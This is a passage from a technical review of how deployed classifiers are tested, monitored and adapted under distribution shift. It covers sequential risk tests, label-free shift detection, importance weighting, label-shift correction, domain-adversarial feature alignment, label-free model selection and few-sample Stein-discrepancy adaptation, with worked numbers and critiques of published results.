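The same change in the inputs can have different effects depending on its cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the software failed to match users with their listening records and filled in zeros, even though their behaviour had not changed.

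They compared two ways of estimating the model's performance without current labels. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the current ones, and assumes covariate shift. Optimal transport pairs current cases with old ones and uses the old cases' labels, and assumes that only the recorded values have changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of leavers the model finds.

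| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was right. With both changes present, they were both worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

Leest and colleagues therefore handle the two causes separately. For example, logs from the data pipeline show that age is now missing for 60% of users. The analyst deletes age from 60% of the old labelled records and fills the gaps as the live system does. The analyst then reweights the old records to match the current population, using only columns that the fault did not affect. Because the altered records have labels, running the model on them gives an estimate of its current performance. Repeating the calculation without the fault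 shows how much a repair would help.

On 12 public datasets with simulated missing values, the combined method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting and 3.4 for assuming no change. In a simulated 12-week run of the subscriber model, one fault affected many records in week 6, but repairing it would have helped little, and much less than repairing a different fault. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users who left almost doubled. In the main experiments, the researchers assumed that an operator had already identified every fault, which may not be true in practice.

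### Repeated testing and false alarms

False alarms accumulate when a hospital checks its model every day. If each day's test uses fresh data and has a 5% false alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. Rerunning a standard test on all the data collected so far does not solve the problem, because random fluctuations will eventually cross a threshold designed for a single test. A Bonferroni correction requires the number of tests to be fixed in advance, and it is too strict when the tests share most of their data.

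Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that an analyst can check after every case. It requires some labels, which may arrive late or in batches. The test follows the running risk, which is the expected loss averaged over all target cases so far. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, this is the average error rate. The analyst calculates an upper confidence bound U on the source risk and, after each new case t, a lower bound L_t on the running risk. The test raises an alarm when

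L_t > U + tolerance

The lower bounds form a confidence sequence, so they are all correct together with a chosen probability, such as 97.5%. Suppose U is also correct with 97.5% probability. If all the bounds are correct and the running risk stays within the tolerance, L_t can never exceed U + tolerance. A false alarm therefore requires an incorrect bound, and the probability that any bound is ever incorrect is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift.

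A simple way to build such a sequence is to divide the permitted 2.5% among all future cases, giving case t a share of 0.025/(t(t + 1)). These shares add up to 0.025. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

L_t = observed error rate − √[ln(40t(t + 1)) / 2t]

Suppose a model had a 10% error rate on 10,000 source cases and the tolerance is 5 points. The upper bound on the source error, U, is then 11.4%, so the lower bound on the target error, L_t, must exceed 16.4% to raise the alarm. If the observed error rate in the target is 25%, this takes about 1,200 labelled cases, compared with about 250 for a single test at a time fixed in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses and can raise the alarm earlier.

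Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, base a similar test on betting. In outline, the test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets, case by case, that the losses will exceed the permitted level. If the risk stays within that level, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so an alarm set to go off when the stake reaches 20 has at most a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends risk monitoring to models that keep updating themselves in use.

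The running risk averages over the whole period, so it can hide a recent failure. If a model has a 10% error rate on its first 10,000 cases and 30% afterwards, the running risk takes more than 3,300 further cases to pass 15%. One remedy is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any test does. The guarantee then covers the average time until a false alarm, not the chance of ever having one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method that detects changes faster when they increase the model's loss more.

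### Monitoring with few labels or none

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing labels with a second model that predicts how large the first model's error will be on each case. A monitor tracks the share of cases with a high predicted error. The second model can be imprecise, as long as it usually ranks high-error cases above the others. In the paper's experiments, it explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors but still flagged 40% to 90% of the high-error cases. Usually no more than a quarter of the flagged cases were false alarms.

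The false alarm guarantee assumes that cases with low error but a high predicted error do not become more common after the shift. If they do, false alarms can increase. The monitor may also miss new errors of a kind the second model cannot detect. The figure of 40% to 90% comes from experiments that left certain groups out of the training data and then reintroduced them, so it does not show how well the second model would perform if the relationship between inputs and labels changed.

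A few true labels can remove the need for such an assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to label the unlabelled cases, then corrects for that model's mistakes with a small labelled sample. For example, suppose the error rate on 10,000 unlabelled cases is 12% by the artificial labels. On 200 cases with true labels, the error rate is 14% by the artificial labels and 20% by the true ones. The corrected estimate is 12% + (20% − 14%) = 18%.

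This estimate is right on average, however bad the artificial labels are, but better ones make it more precise. If replacing the true label with the artificial one changes whether the monitored model's prediction counts as correct in 10% of cases, the estimate in the example has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 using only the 200 true labels. Matching that precision without artificial labels would take about 320 true labels. Zhang and colleagues use these estimates in the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas and keep its false alarm guarantee. The open-source library MAPIE provides the original test.

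The labelled cases must be a random sample of the cases the model receives. If doctors order a confirming test only for patients the model flags, the sample contains none of the patients the model wrongly cleared, and the correction will miss those errors. A hospital can avoid this by testing a few randomly chosen patients each week, whatever the model predicted.

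## How is a model adapted with many unlabelled examples from the new environment?

When monitoring shows that a model has got worse, the hospital may already hold thousands of records from its own patients, most of them without a confirmed diagnosis. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses this unlabelled target data, together with the labelled source data, to repair the model. The methods differ in what they assume has stayed the same. Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, and label-shift correction assumes label shift. Feature alignment assumes that some features have similar distributions in both places and predict the label in the same way.

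### Importance weighting

Suppose 80% of the source patients are under 65, but only half of the target patients are. A model is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, so its source error is 8%. If each younger source patient counts as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of a case and each older one as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 cases, the error rate becomes 12.5%, which is the model's error on the target population, calculated using only source labels.

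The general weight follows from writing the average target loss as a sum over all inputs and labels, then multiplying and dividing by the source probability:

Σ Q(x, y) loss(x, y) = Σ P(x, y) × [Q(x, y) / P(x, y)] × loss(x, y)

The right-hand side is an average over source cases, each multiplied by the ratio in brackets. Under covariate shift Q(y | x) = P(y | x), so these factors cancel and the weight depends only on the input:

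w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

Training on the weighted source cases therefore minimises an estimate of the target error. The source must contain every kind of input that occurs in the target. If the new hospital treats children and the old one did not, weighting cannot replace the missing cases.

An analyst can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, using equal numbers of each, instead of estimating the two densities separately. If the classifier gives an input a probability c of coming from the target, that input's weight is c/(1 − c), so a probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4. This only works if the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

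### The cost of unequal weights

Weighting makes an estimate noisier because a few heavily weighted cases dominate it. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally noisy estimate. In the age example, it is 64% of the actual sample size.

For a large sample, the useful share is 1 divided by the average of w² over the source, because the average of w is 1. Suppose one feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and its mean moves from 0 to d. The ratio of the two densities is

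w(x) = exp(dx − d²/2)

The average of exp(2dx) for a standard normal x is exp(2d²), so the average of w² is exp(2d² − d²) = exp(d²). The useful share of the sample is therefore exp(−d²).

| Shift d, in standard deviations | Useful share | Out of 10,000 source cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 7,788 |
| 1 | 37% | 3,679 |
| 2 | 2% | 183 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1 |

Small shifts in many features can reduce the effective sample size as much as a large shift in one. For independent features the values of d² add up, so a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in each of 50 features reduces the effective sample size to about 1% of the original. Many of those features may be unrelated to the label. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* that a shift in an irrelevant feature changes the weights and can make the weighted loss noisier, even when the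 analyst knows the exact ratio.

Their method first trains a network to reduce each input to a few features that predict the label, then estimates the weights from those features alone. Under their assumptions, the upper bound on the extra error shrinks with the sample size n as n^(−β/(2β + p)), where p is the number of raw inputs and β measures how smooth the relevant functions are. With k learned features, k replaces p. For β = 2, ten times as much data lowers the bound by about 4% with 100 raw inputs and by about 40% with five learned features. The gain depends on the learned features keeping all the information about the label. If they lose some, two patients with the same features may have different risks at the two hospitals, and the covariate shift assumption fails. In experiments on six datasets, the full method had the highest average accuracy of four variants, which differed in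 whether they learned features and where they applied weights.

### When weighting changes the model

Weighting is useful when no model in the chosen class can match the true relation between input and label everywhere. For example, when a straight line is fitted to a curve, the weights determine which part of the curve it follows best. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces this point to work by Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000. If the class does contain the true relation, ordinary training on the source finds it without weights.

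When the model class contains the true relationship between inputs and labels, weighting can do harm because it discards information. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of such problems, no method beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor, even if it uses target data. Weighting is the best approach, again up to a constant factor, in certain worst cases where the model class is wrong.

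An experiment with simulated covariate shift in *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) fits this account. A flexible classifier had an accuracy of 85% to 89% with seven weighting methods, compared with 88% without weighting. With a linear classifier, the weighted versions did significantly better than the unweighted one.

Large neural networks can classify every training case correctly, so they may not have to trade one error against another. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The class weights had a strong effect early in training, but the effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks trained with very different class weights agreed about as often as networks that differed only in their random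 starting values. Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern in a language model trained to recognise paraphrases.

Byrd and Lipton's explanation draws on a result for linear models. When a boundary can separate the two classes perfectly, long training moves it towards the position with the widest margin. That position depends on where the points are, whatever their weights. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored part of the effect of weighting, and batch normalisation seemed to do so too. But the size of the effect depended on the penalty's strength, which they knew of no principled way to set.

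Stopping training early is another option. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on 100 examples each of two handwritten digits and 10 each of two others. Without re-weighting, the network could distinguish the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With re-weighting, it improved on all four at a similar pace and could distinguish them by about step 70. In their simplified model, both kinds of training end at the same solution, so re-weighting helps only for a limited time. Someone adapting a model without target labels would have to guess when to stop.

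### Correcting for label shift

If only the label frequencies have changed, the weight depends on the label instead of the input: w(y) = Q(y)/P(y). The new frequencies are unknown, but an analyst can estimate them from an existing classifier's predictions.

The classifier in the earlier examples has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10, so it flags a share of patients equal to 0.10 + 0.70 × prevalence. If it flags 24% at a new hospital, the prevalence there is (0.24 − 0.10)/0.70 = 0.20. The prevalence at the source hospital was 0.10, so sick patients get a weight of 0.20/0.10 = 2 and healthy ones a weight of 0.80/0.90 = 0.89.

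With more than two labels, the analyst solves one such equation for each possible prediction. Let C be the confusion matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the share of source cases that receive prediction i and have true label j. Let m be the list of shares of target cases that receive each prediction. Under label shift, cases with label j receive prediction i as often as before, and there are w(j) times as many of them, so

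m = C w, and therefore w = C⁻¹ m

In the example, the first row of C is (0.08, 0.09), and 0.08 × 2 + 0.09 × 0.89 gives the observed 0.24. The black-box shift test of Lipton, Wang and Smola relies on the same equation and has the same requirements, including an invertible C.

Correcting the classifier's probabilities instead of retraining it avoids the problem of weights losing their effect during long training. The correction multiplies a patient's odds of disease by the ratio of the "sick" weight to the "healthy" weight. Here that ratio is 2.25, so a probability of 30% becomes 49%. The method requires the original probabilities to be accurate for source patients.

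A better classifier gives a more precise estimate. With 1,000 target patients, and with the sensitivity and false positive rate known exactly, the estimated prevalence of 20% has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. If the sensitivity were 0.40 and the false positive rate 0.30, the standard error would be about 15 points, because the random variation in the alarm rate would be divided by the difference between the two rates, which would be 0.10 instead of 0.70.

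A wrong assumption causes errors that more data cannot remove. Suppose the prevalence is still 10%, but a different scanner raises the false positive rate to 0.15. The classifier then flags 21.5% of patients, and the formula gives a prevalence of 16%. The hospital would raise every patient's predicted risk although its patients are no sicker than before.

### A bound on the target error

Weighting leaves the inputs as they are. Feature alignment changes how the model represents them, so that source and target data look alike to the part of the model that makes the prediction. The theoretical argument for it is a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed in papers from 2007 to 2010, and which Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate. For a classifier h from a class of models H, and leaving out a term that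 shrinks as the samples grow,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the error rates of h on the target and the source. The middle term, ½ d(S, T), uses pairs of models in H to measure how much the source and target inputs differ. It is the largest gap, over all such pairs, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in H can achieve.

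If the source error is 5%, the largest gap is 10 percentage points and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 19%.

The proof compares h with h*, the model whose source and target errors add up to λ. Whenever h is wrong on a target case, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most ½ d(S, T). On the source, they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

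An analyst can estimate the source error from labelled source data and the middle term from unlabelled inputs. Estimating λ would require target labels.

### Training a network to align its features

A neural network first turns an input into a list of features and then predicts the label from them. If the bound is applied to the features, training can reduce its first two terms together. The loss has the form

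classification error on source cases + λ_a × difference between source and target features

where λ_a is a number that sets the strength of the alignment.

One way to measure the difference is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the kernel distance used earlier for testing. The deep adaptation network (DAN), introduced by Mingsheng Long and colleagues in 2015, uses MMD during training. Each training step takes a small batch of labelled source cases and a batch of unlabelled target cases. It computes the classification loss from the source labels and MMD² from the two sets of features, then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce their weighted sum. *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (Tran, Lahni and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and gives MMD² a weight of 0.05.

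The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues described in 2016, replaces the kernel with a second classifier. This domain classifier learns to predict from the features whether each case comes from the source or the target. The rest of the network learns to predict the source labels using features that make the domain classifier fail. A gradient reversal layer between the two lets them train at the same time. This layer passes the features on unchanged but flips the sign of the training signal that travels back from the domain classifier, so the features change in ways that hinder the domain classifier. Tran and colleagues increase the strength of the reversed signal gradually over the first 500 steps because training is otherwise unstable at the start.

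If the domain classifier ends up at 50% accuracy, the features may be aligned, or the classifier may be too small or poorly trained to find the remaining difference. A classifier two-sample test can miss a shift for the same reason.

### Why alignment can fail

Aligning the features can increase λ, and unlabelled data cannot reveal the increase. Zhao and colleagues construct an example with a single input. In the source, the input lies between −1 and 0, and cases in the upper half of that range are positive. In the target, it lies between 1 and 2, and cases in the lower half are positive. A model that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive classifies every case correctly in both, so λ is zero before alignment.

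A network could align the source and target by adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the upper half is now positive in the source and negative in the target, so any rule that is right about a feature value in one domain is wrong about it in the other. The two error rates therefore add up to 1. A network that learns the source perfectly gets every target case wrong, even though the first two terms of the bound are zero.

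Alignment also conflicts with any change in label frequencies. Suppose half of the source cases and a fifth of the target cases are positive. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both, a classifier that uses them must label the same share r of cases positive in both. The source error is at least |r − 0.5| and the target error is at least |r − 0.2|, so they sum to at least 0.3. A classifier with no errors on the source would therefore misclassify at least 30% of target cases.

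*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves this result for two groups of people, and the same argument applies to source and target. The bound in Zhao and colleagues' paper also covers partial alignment, but it is much looser and gives only 0.04 for this example.

When a condition is rare, the problem is worse than the error rate suggests. If the prevalence is 10% at the hospital and 2% at the clinic, the error rates at the two sites must add up to at least 0.08, which is a small total. But a classifier that is perfect at the hospital would flag 10% of the clinic's patients, and at least four out of five of those patients would not have the condition.

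In simulations, Lalou and colleagues tested six alignment methods that transform the source inputs to match the target. These methods raised accuracy from 66% to between 76% and 82% when the inputs for each label had shifted, but lowered it from 85% to between 57% and 73% when only the label frequencies had changed.

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on pairs of digit datasets with different label frequencies. In all four experiments, target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The theory predicts this pattern, though the fall could also have other causes, such as DANN matching digits in one dataset to the wrong digits in the other.

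*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proposes matching the features within each label instead of overall. In the example above, weighting positive source cases by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and negative ones by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 makes the source label frequencies equal to the target's before alignment, which removes the conflict. The analyst still has to estimate those weights without target labels.

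### Choosing settings without target labels

Every alignment method has settings, such as the strength of the alignment and the number of training steps. Developers normally choose the values that give the best accuracy on labelled validation data, but here the target data has no labels. Research benchmarks do include target labels, and *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) criticises the habit of using these labels to tune the methods being tested. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) notes that results obtained this way are best read as an upper limit on what a method could achieve.

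There are several substitutes, often called validators. The simplest is accuracy on held-out source data, which *RLSbench* (2023) uses to compare adaptation methods. It cannot detect a model that does well on the source and badly on the target. Importance-weighted validation corrects the source accuracy with density-ratio weights, which reduces the effective sample size, as described above. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced Deep Embedded Validation (DEV), which computes the weights from the network's features and adds a correction that reduces the noise.

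Other validators use the model's predictions on the target data. Some give higher scores to confident predictions, so a model that is confidently wrong can score well. Circular validation adapts a model to the target and uses it to label the target data. It then adapts a second model from this labelled data back to the source and compares the second model's predictions with the true source labels.

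Lalou and colleagues measured how well five of these scores and a newer one, MixVal, correlated with true target accuracy. The correlation was 0.71 for circular validation, 0.56 for importance weighting, 0.34 for MixVal, and 0.06 or less for DEV and two scores based on the target predictions. Even the two best scores were imprecise, as models with a nearly perfect score under either one had true accuracies anywhere from 50% to 100%.

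### Comparisons with ordinary training

*SKADA-Bench* covers 51 pairs of source and target data, including images, text, tables and brain signals. Most of the weighting methods did about as well as training on the source alone. Lalou and colleagues suspect that the source and target inputs did not overlap enough. When overlap is too low, tuning often selects almost equal weights.

The most reliable of the 20 methods that do not train a deep network were simple. Linear optimal transport, which rescales and shifts the source data to match the target's mean and covariance, raised accuracy from 59% to 82% on newsgroup posts and from 55% to 61% on brain signals, but made no difference on product reviews. Some methods failed completely. Transfer component analysis, which looks for a small set of features with a low MMD, was 4% accurate on photographs of office objects, compared with 65% for source-only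 training.

The table gives the accuracy of some deep networks on the four datasets where the researchers tested them.

| Training | Digits | Office objects | Household and office objects | Brain signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 85% | 77% | 58% | 54% |
| DAN (aligns features with MMD) | 86% | 75% | 56% | 53% |
| DANN (domain classifier) | 90% | 79% | 59% | 41% |
| Minimum class confusion | 93% | 83% | 66% | 53% |
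| Labelled target data | 98% | 96% | 83% | 56% |

Minimum class confusion trains the network to split its predictions less between classes on target examples, rather than aligning features. It did best of these methods on all three image tasks. DAN hardly differed from source-only training, and DANN lost 13 percentage points on the brain signals. Each result comes from a single split of the data, so differences of one or two points mean little. The figures are also slightly inflated, because the researchers used target labels to choose the validator for each method.

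In medical imaging, the results of adaptation can depend heavily on which model is selected. For *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) used ten adaptation methods to train over 80,000 models to recognise Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, pneumonia on chest X-rays and glaucoma on images of the retina. They then used 13 validators to select among the models. Across eleven pairs of datasets, the best adapted model had an average accuracy of 84.5%, compared with 87.5% for models trained on labelled target data. But even the validator that worked best for each pair selected a model 6.4 points worse on average, and no validator was reliable across all the pairs.

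A fair comparison also requires selecting the source-only model without target labels, because that model's accuracy depends on when training stops. The table shows such a comparison for one pair of Alzheimer's datasets.

| How the model is chosen | Source-only model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| DEV-N, a variant of DEV | 80.9% | 85.7% |
| Error on held-out source data | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| DEV | 78.0% | 84.4% |
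| InfoMax, which rewards confident and varied predictions | 84.2% | 83.2% |
| True target labels | 88.2% | 93.2% |

Xiong and colleagues list results for eight validators on this pair. The adapted model was better under five of them, in one case by only 0.1 points. DEV and its variant were among the best here, but DEV was nearly useless in *SKADA-Bench*, so a validator's success on one kind of data is only weak evidence that it will work on another.

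Part of the gap to the best available model may be due to chance. The researchers divided the 391 target scans into five parts for testing, so each accuracy is based on about 78 scans, and luck probably raised the highest of the 1,350 accuracies. On the other hand, the researchers needed target labels to identify the best validator for each pair, and a hospital would have to choose one without those labels.

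Combining validators works better than relying on one. The procedure in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) uses each validator to pick one model from each adaptation method. It averages the picked models' predictions for each target case, then selects the model that agrees most with the averages. Over seven pairs of datasets, the selected models had an average accuracy of 84.5%, compared with 81.5% for models chosen by the best single validator and 90.8% for the best available models. The selection can still be wrong if most of the picked models make the same mistake.

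Adaptation helps less when a model already suits the target. Tran and colleagues trained small classifiers on product and restaurant reviews, using text features from large, frozen pretrained models. On film reviews, no combination of alignment losses improved the F1 score, which was already high. On financial news, MMD and DANN together raised the score of the smallest general model from 0.31 to 0.64, but DANN lowered the score of FinBERT, a model pretrained on financial text, from 0.90 to 0.80. The financial test set had only 93 sentences, which were also the unlabelled data for adaptation, so the large gain is better evidence than the smaller loss.

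The choice of source dataset and pretrained model may therefore matter more than the choice of alignment method. *PAS* (2026) introduces a score that ranks source datasets and pretrained models before adaptation, and reports that the score correlates highly with final target accuracy on four image benchmarks.

A hospital that adapts a model should keep the source-only version as a candidate and label some target cases to make the final choice. With 200 labelled cases, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. This is precise enough to reject a badly adapted model but not to pick the best of a thousand, so the hospital should first use validators to reduce the candidates to a handful.

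## What works when only a few examples from the new environment exist?

Most adaptation methods assume plentiful unlabelled target data. But a new clinic may have records of only 30 patients, and a model that reads brain signals may have only a short recording from each new patient. Feature alignment must then match a large source dataset to a very small target sample.

### Why alignment falters

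Office31 is a benchmark of office objects in 31 categories, photographed in three ways. If every category were equally common, a random sample of 32 images would miss about 11 of the 31. An alignment method does not have the target labels, so it pushes source features from the missing categories towards the features of other objects. A real change in label frequencies causes the same problem, but in a sample this small it can happen by chance. A domain classifier can also memorise the 32 images, and the network then adapts to their quirks.

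Scarce target data hurts some methods more than others. In *Stein Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, von Seeger, Zou and Lerman (2025) cut the Office31 target data to 32 images. The accuracy of DANN, which uses a domain classifier, fell from 88.4% to 79.1%, below the 81.0% of source-only training. DAN, which aligns features with MMD, fell only from 84.0% to 82.7%.

### Aligning the source with a fitted target distribution

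Von Seeger and colleagues replace the usual alignment loss with a Stein discrepancy. Each training step turns source and target images into features z and computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the target features. A Gaussian distribution with these values has the score

s(z) = −Σ⁻¹(z − μ)

The Stein discrepancy then measures how far the source features are from this Gaussian, and training minimises it together with the classification error on source cases. One version uses the kernel formula for KSD², and another trains a second network to find the function that best separates the source features from the fitted distribution. A mixture of Gaussians can replace the single one if the target features form groups.

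The discrepancy averages over the source features and uses the target features only to fit a distribution. This helps if the features are roughly Gaussian, because a few dozen target images then give information about regions where none of them fall. Sampling error remains, however, and the error from fitting a Gaussian to m target images shrinks as 1/√m, the same rate as for an ordinary average.

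The covariance Σ is especially hard to estimate. With the default of 256 features, 32 images vary in at most 31 directions, so the estimated Σ has no inverse. The method adds a small constant to make it invertible, and this constant alone determines the estimate in the other 225 directions.

The method may match little more than the source and target averages. For the kernel version with one Gaussian, the researchers searched for good settings on one dataset and chose a kernel width of 284. If the features lie much closer together than that, every similarity is nearly 1, and KSD² is approximately the squared length of Σ⁻¹(source mean − target mean).

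### What the error bound covers

For a labelling function f of length at most 1 in the kernel's function space, von Seeger and colleagues prove that

ε_T(f) ≤ ε_S(f) + 2 KSD + C

where ε_T and ε_S are the target and source errors. The proof treats KSD as an MMD with a special kernel and inserts it into an existing bound for MMD. The term C depends on the class of functions, the sample sizes and the lowest errors achievable on the source and target. As in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, unlabelled data cannot show whether alignment has made that last part larger.

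The bound gives a reason to reduce KSD but no reason to prefer it to MMD when target data are scarce. The bound uses the exact KSD, and the researchers leave the error from estimating KSD with few target examples to future work.

### Results with 32 to 550 target images

The researchers added the Stein loss to two existing methods. The joint adaptation network (JAN) aligns features with MMD. Graph spectral alignment (SPA) represents the source and target features as graphs and aligns the graphs' properties. SPA also uses a domain classifier, which the Stein loss replaces. Besides Office31, the researchers used Office-Home, which has 65 categories of household and office objects, and VisDA-2017, where a model learns from synthetic images and classifies real ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the source-only model, four competing methods and two of the seven Stein versions.

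| Training | Office31, all target images | Office31, 32 images | Office-Home, all | Office-Home, 1% or at least 32 | VisDA, 1% (550) | VisDA, 0.1% (55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 80.7 | 81.0 | 59.8 | 59.7 | 54.1 | 52.8 |
| DAN | 84.0 | 82.7 | 61.8 | 61.2 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| DANN | 88.4 | 79.1 | 65.7 | 56.8 | 71.6 | 67.1 |
| JAN | 87.9 | 82.3 | 66.3 | 61.3 | 68.3 | 63.4 |
| JAN design, Stein loss (mixture) | 85.2 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
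| SPA | 90.4 | 86.5 | 74.9 | 70.9 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| SPA with Stein loss (one Gaussian) | 89.4 | 91.7 | 74.3 | 73.0 | 75.6 | 74.5 |

SPA with the Stein loss had the highest accuracy in three of the four scarce settings, and ordinary SPA led on VisDA with 550 images. The researchers give 90% for Office31 and 72% for Office-Home in their text, slightly less than in their tables. They say they averaged the three best runs, but the table averages match the single best run for each pair of datasets, which may explain the difference. Picking the best runs, whether one or three, requires target labels, which a user of the method would not have.

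The lead over ordinary SPA rests on very few images. With 32 target images, every Office31 accuracy of the SPA methods is a multiple of 1/32, such as 29/32 = 90.6%, and the two VisDA figures for 55 images match 40/55 and 41/55. The other methods' figures do not follow this pattern, so the researchers probably scored the SPA methods on only the small target sample and the others on the full target data. If so, the Stein loss classified only one more image correctly than ordinary SPA on VisDA, 10 more out of 192 on Office31 and 10 more out of 486 on Office-Home. This would also explain why SPA's accuracy on VisDA was higher with 550 target images than with all 55,000.

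Von Seeger and colleagues warn that the SPA methods' results varied greatly between runs when data were scarce. They report a standard deviation of 11.9 points for the Stein version on Office-Home, but that figure is the square root of the summed variances for the 12 pairs. Averaging the variances before taking the square root gives 3.4 points. Both figures cover only the three best runs, so the spread across all runs could be larger.

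The comparison with JAN is more informative because the scoring appears to be the same. With the smallest samples, the Stein loss beat JAN by 3 to 5 points. However, the researchers tuned their own method and left the rivals at their default settings. One rival, which makes the features larger instead of matching distributions, still came within 1.8 points of the Stein version on Office31 and 0.2 points on Office-Home. Another beat the Stein version on VisDA with 55 images, scoring 70.7%. The Stein version also did worse than JAN on Office31 with all the target data, so its accuracy has less room to fall when data become scarce. Testing the tuned model without the Stein loss would show how much of the gain comes from that loss.

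### Do unequal samples make MMD raise false alarms?

Von Seeger and colleagues argue that MMD performs poorly when sample sizes are very unequal, and cite a false alarm rate of up to 100% with samples of 50 and 1,000. Xu and Reinert (2022) reported this figure in *A Kernelised Stein Statistic for Assessing Implicit Generative Models*. They ran 100 trials at the 5% level, drawing both samples from the same three-dimensional normal distribution and keeping one sample at 50 cases.

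| Size of the other sample | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 8% | 6% | 36% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| MMDAgg | 6% | 7% | 2% | 3% | 2% | 5% |

A correct permutation test cannot produce the results in the MMD row. When both samples come from the same distribution, the actual split is among the most extreme 5% of all splits in at most 5% of trials, however unequal the sample sizes. Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025) note in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* that permutation can give valid thresholds for finite samples.

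An error in how Xu and Reinert computed the threshold is a more likely explanation for the MMD result than their informal one, which is that the average of a small sample is noisy and a good kernel detects the noise. Every reshuffled sample of 50 contains the same kind of noise, so a threshold set by permutation already allows for it. MMDAgg also uses permutation, and it stayed close to 5% on the same task. Xu and Reinert describe permutation with the correct group sizes as the way to simulate the null distribution, but they do not say explicitly that the MMD row used it.

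KSD's false alarm rate in the same experiment was 2% to 8%, but that test used the exact normal density, so the result is no evidence of how KSD would perform with a density fitted to 50 cases. A false alarm rate is also weak evidence of how well MMD works as a training loss. DAN's small losses in the table are more direct evidence.

A small target sample limits a test's power even when source data is plentiful. When two samples of sizes n and N come from the same distribution, the typical fluctuation of the MMD² estimate is proportional to 1/n + 1/N. With 50 target cases, increasing the source sample from 50 to 1,000 nearly halves this fluctuation, but increasing it to a million reduces it hardly any further. Wei and colleagues show that the size of the smaller sample determines the scale of the estimate's distribution. Earlier methods for learning a kernel assumed samples of equal size,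 so analysts often discarded source data. Wei and colleagues derive a criterion for learning the kernel that uses all the source data.

With very small samples, a permutation test is also safer than one that relies on an approximate threshold. In *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025), the full MMD test kept its 5% false alarm rate with 10 cases per sample, but the permutation-free test that splits the data and a block-based test did not.

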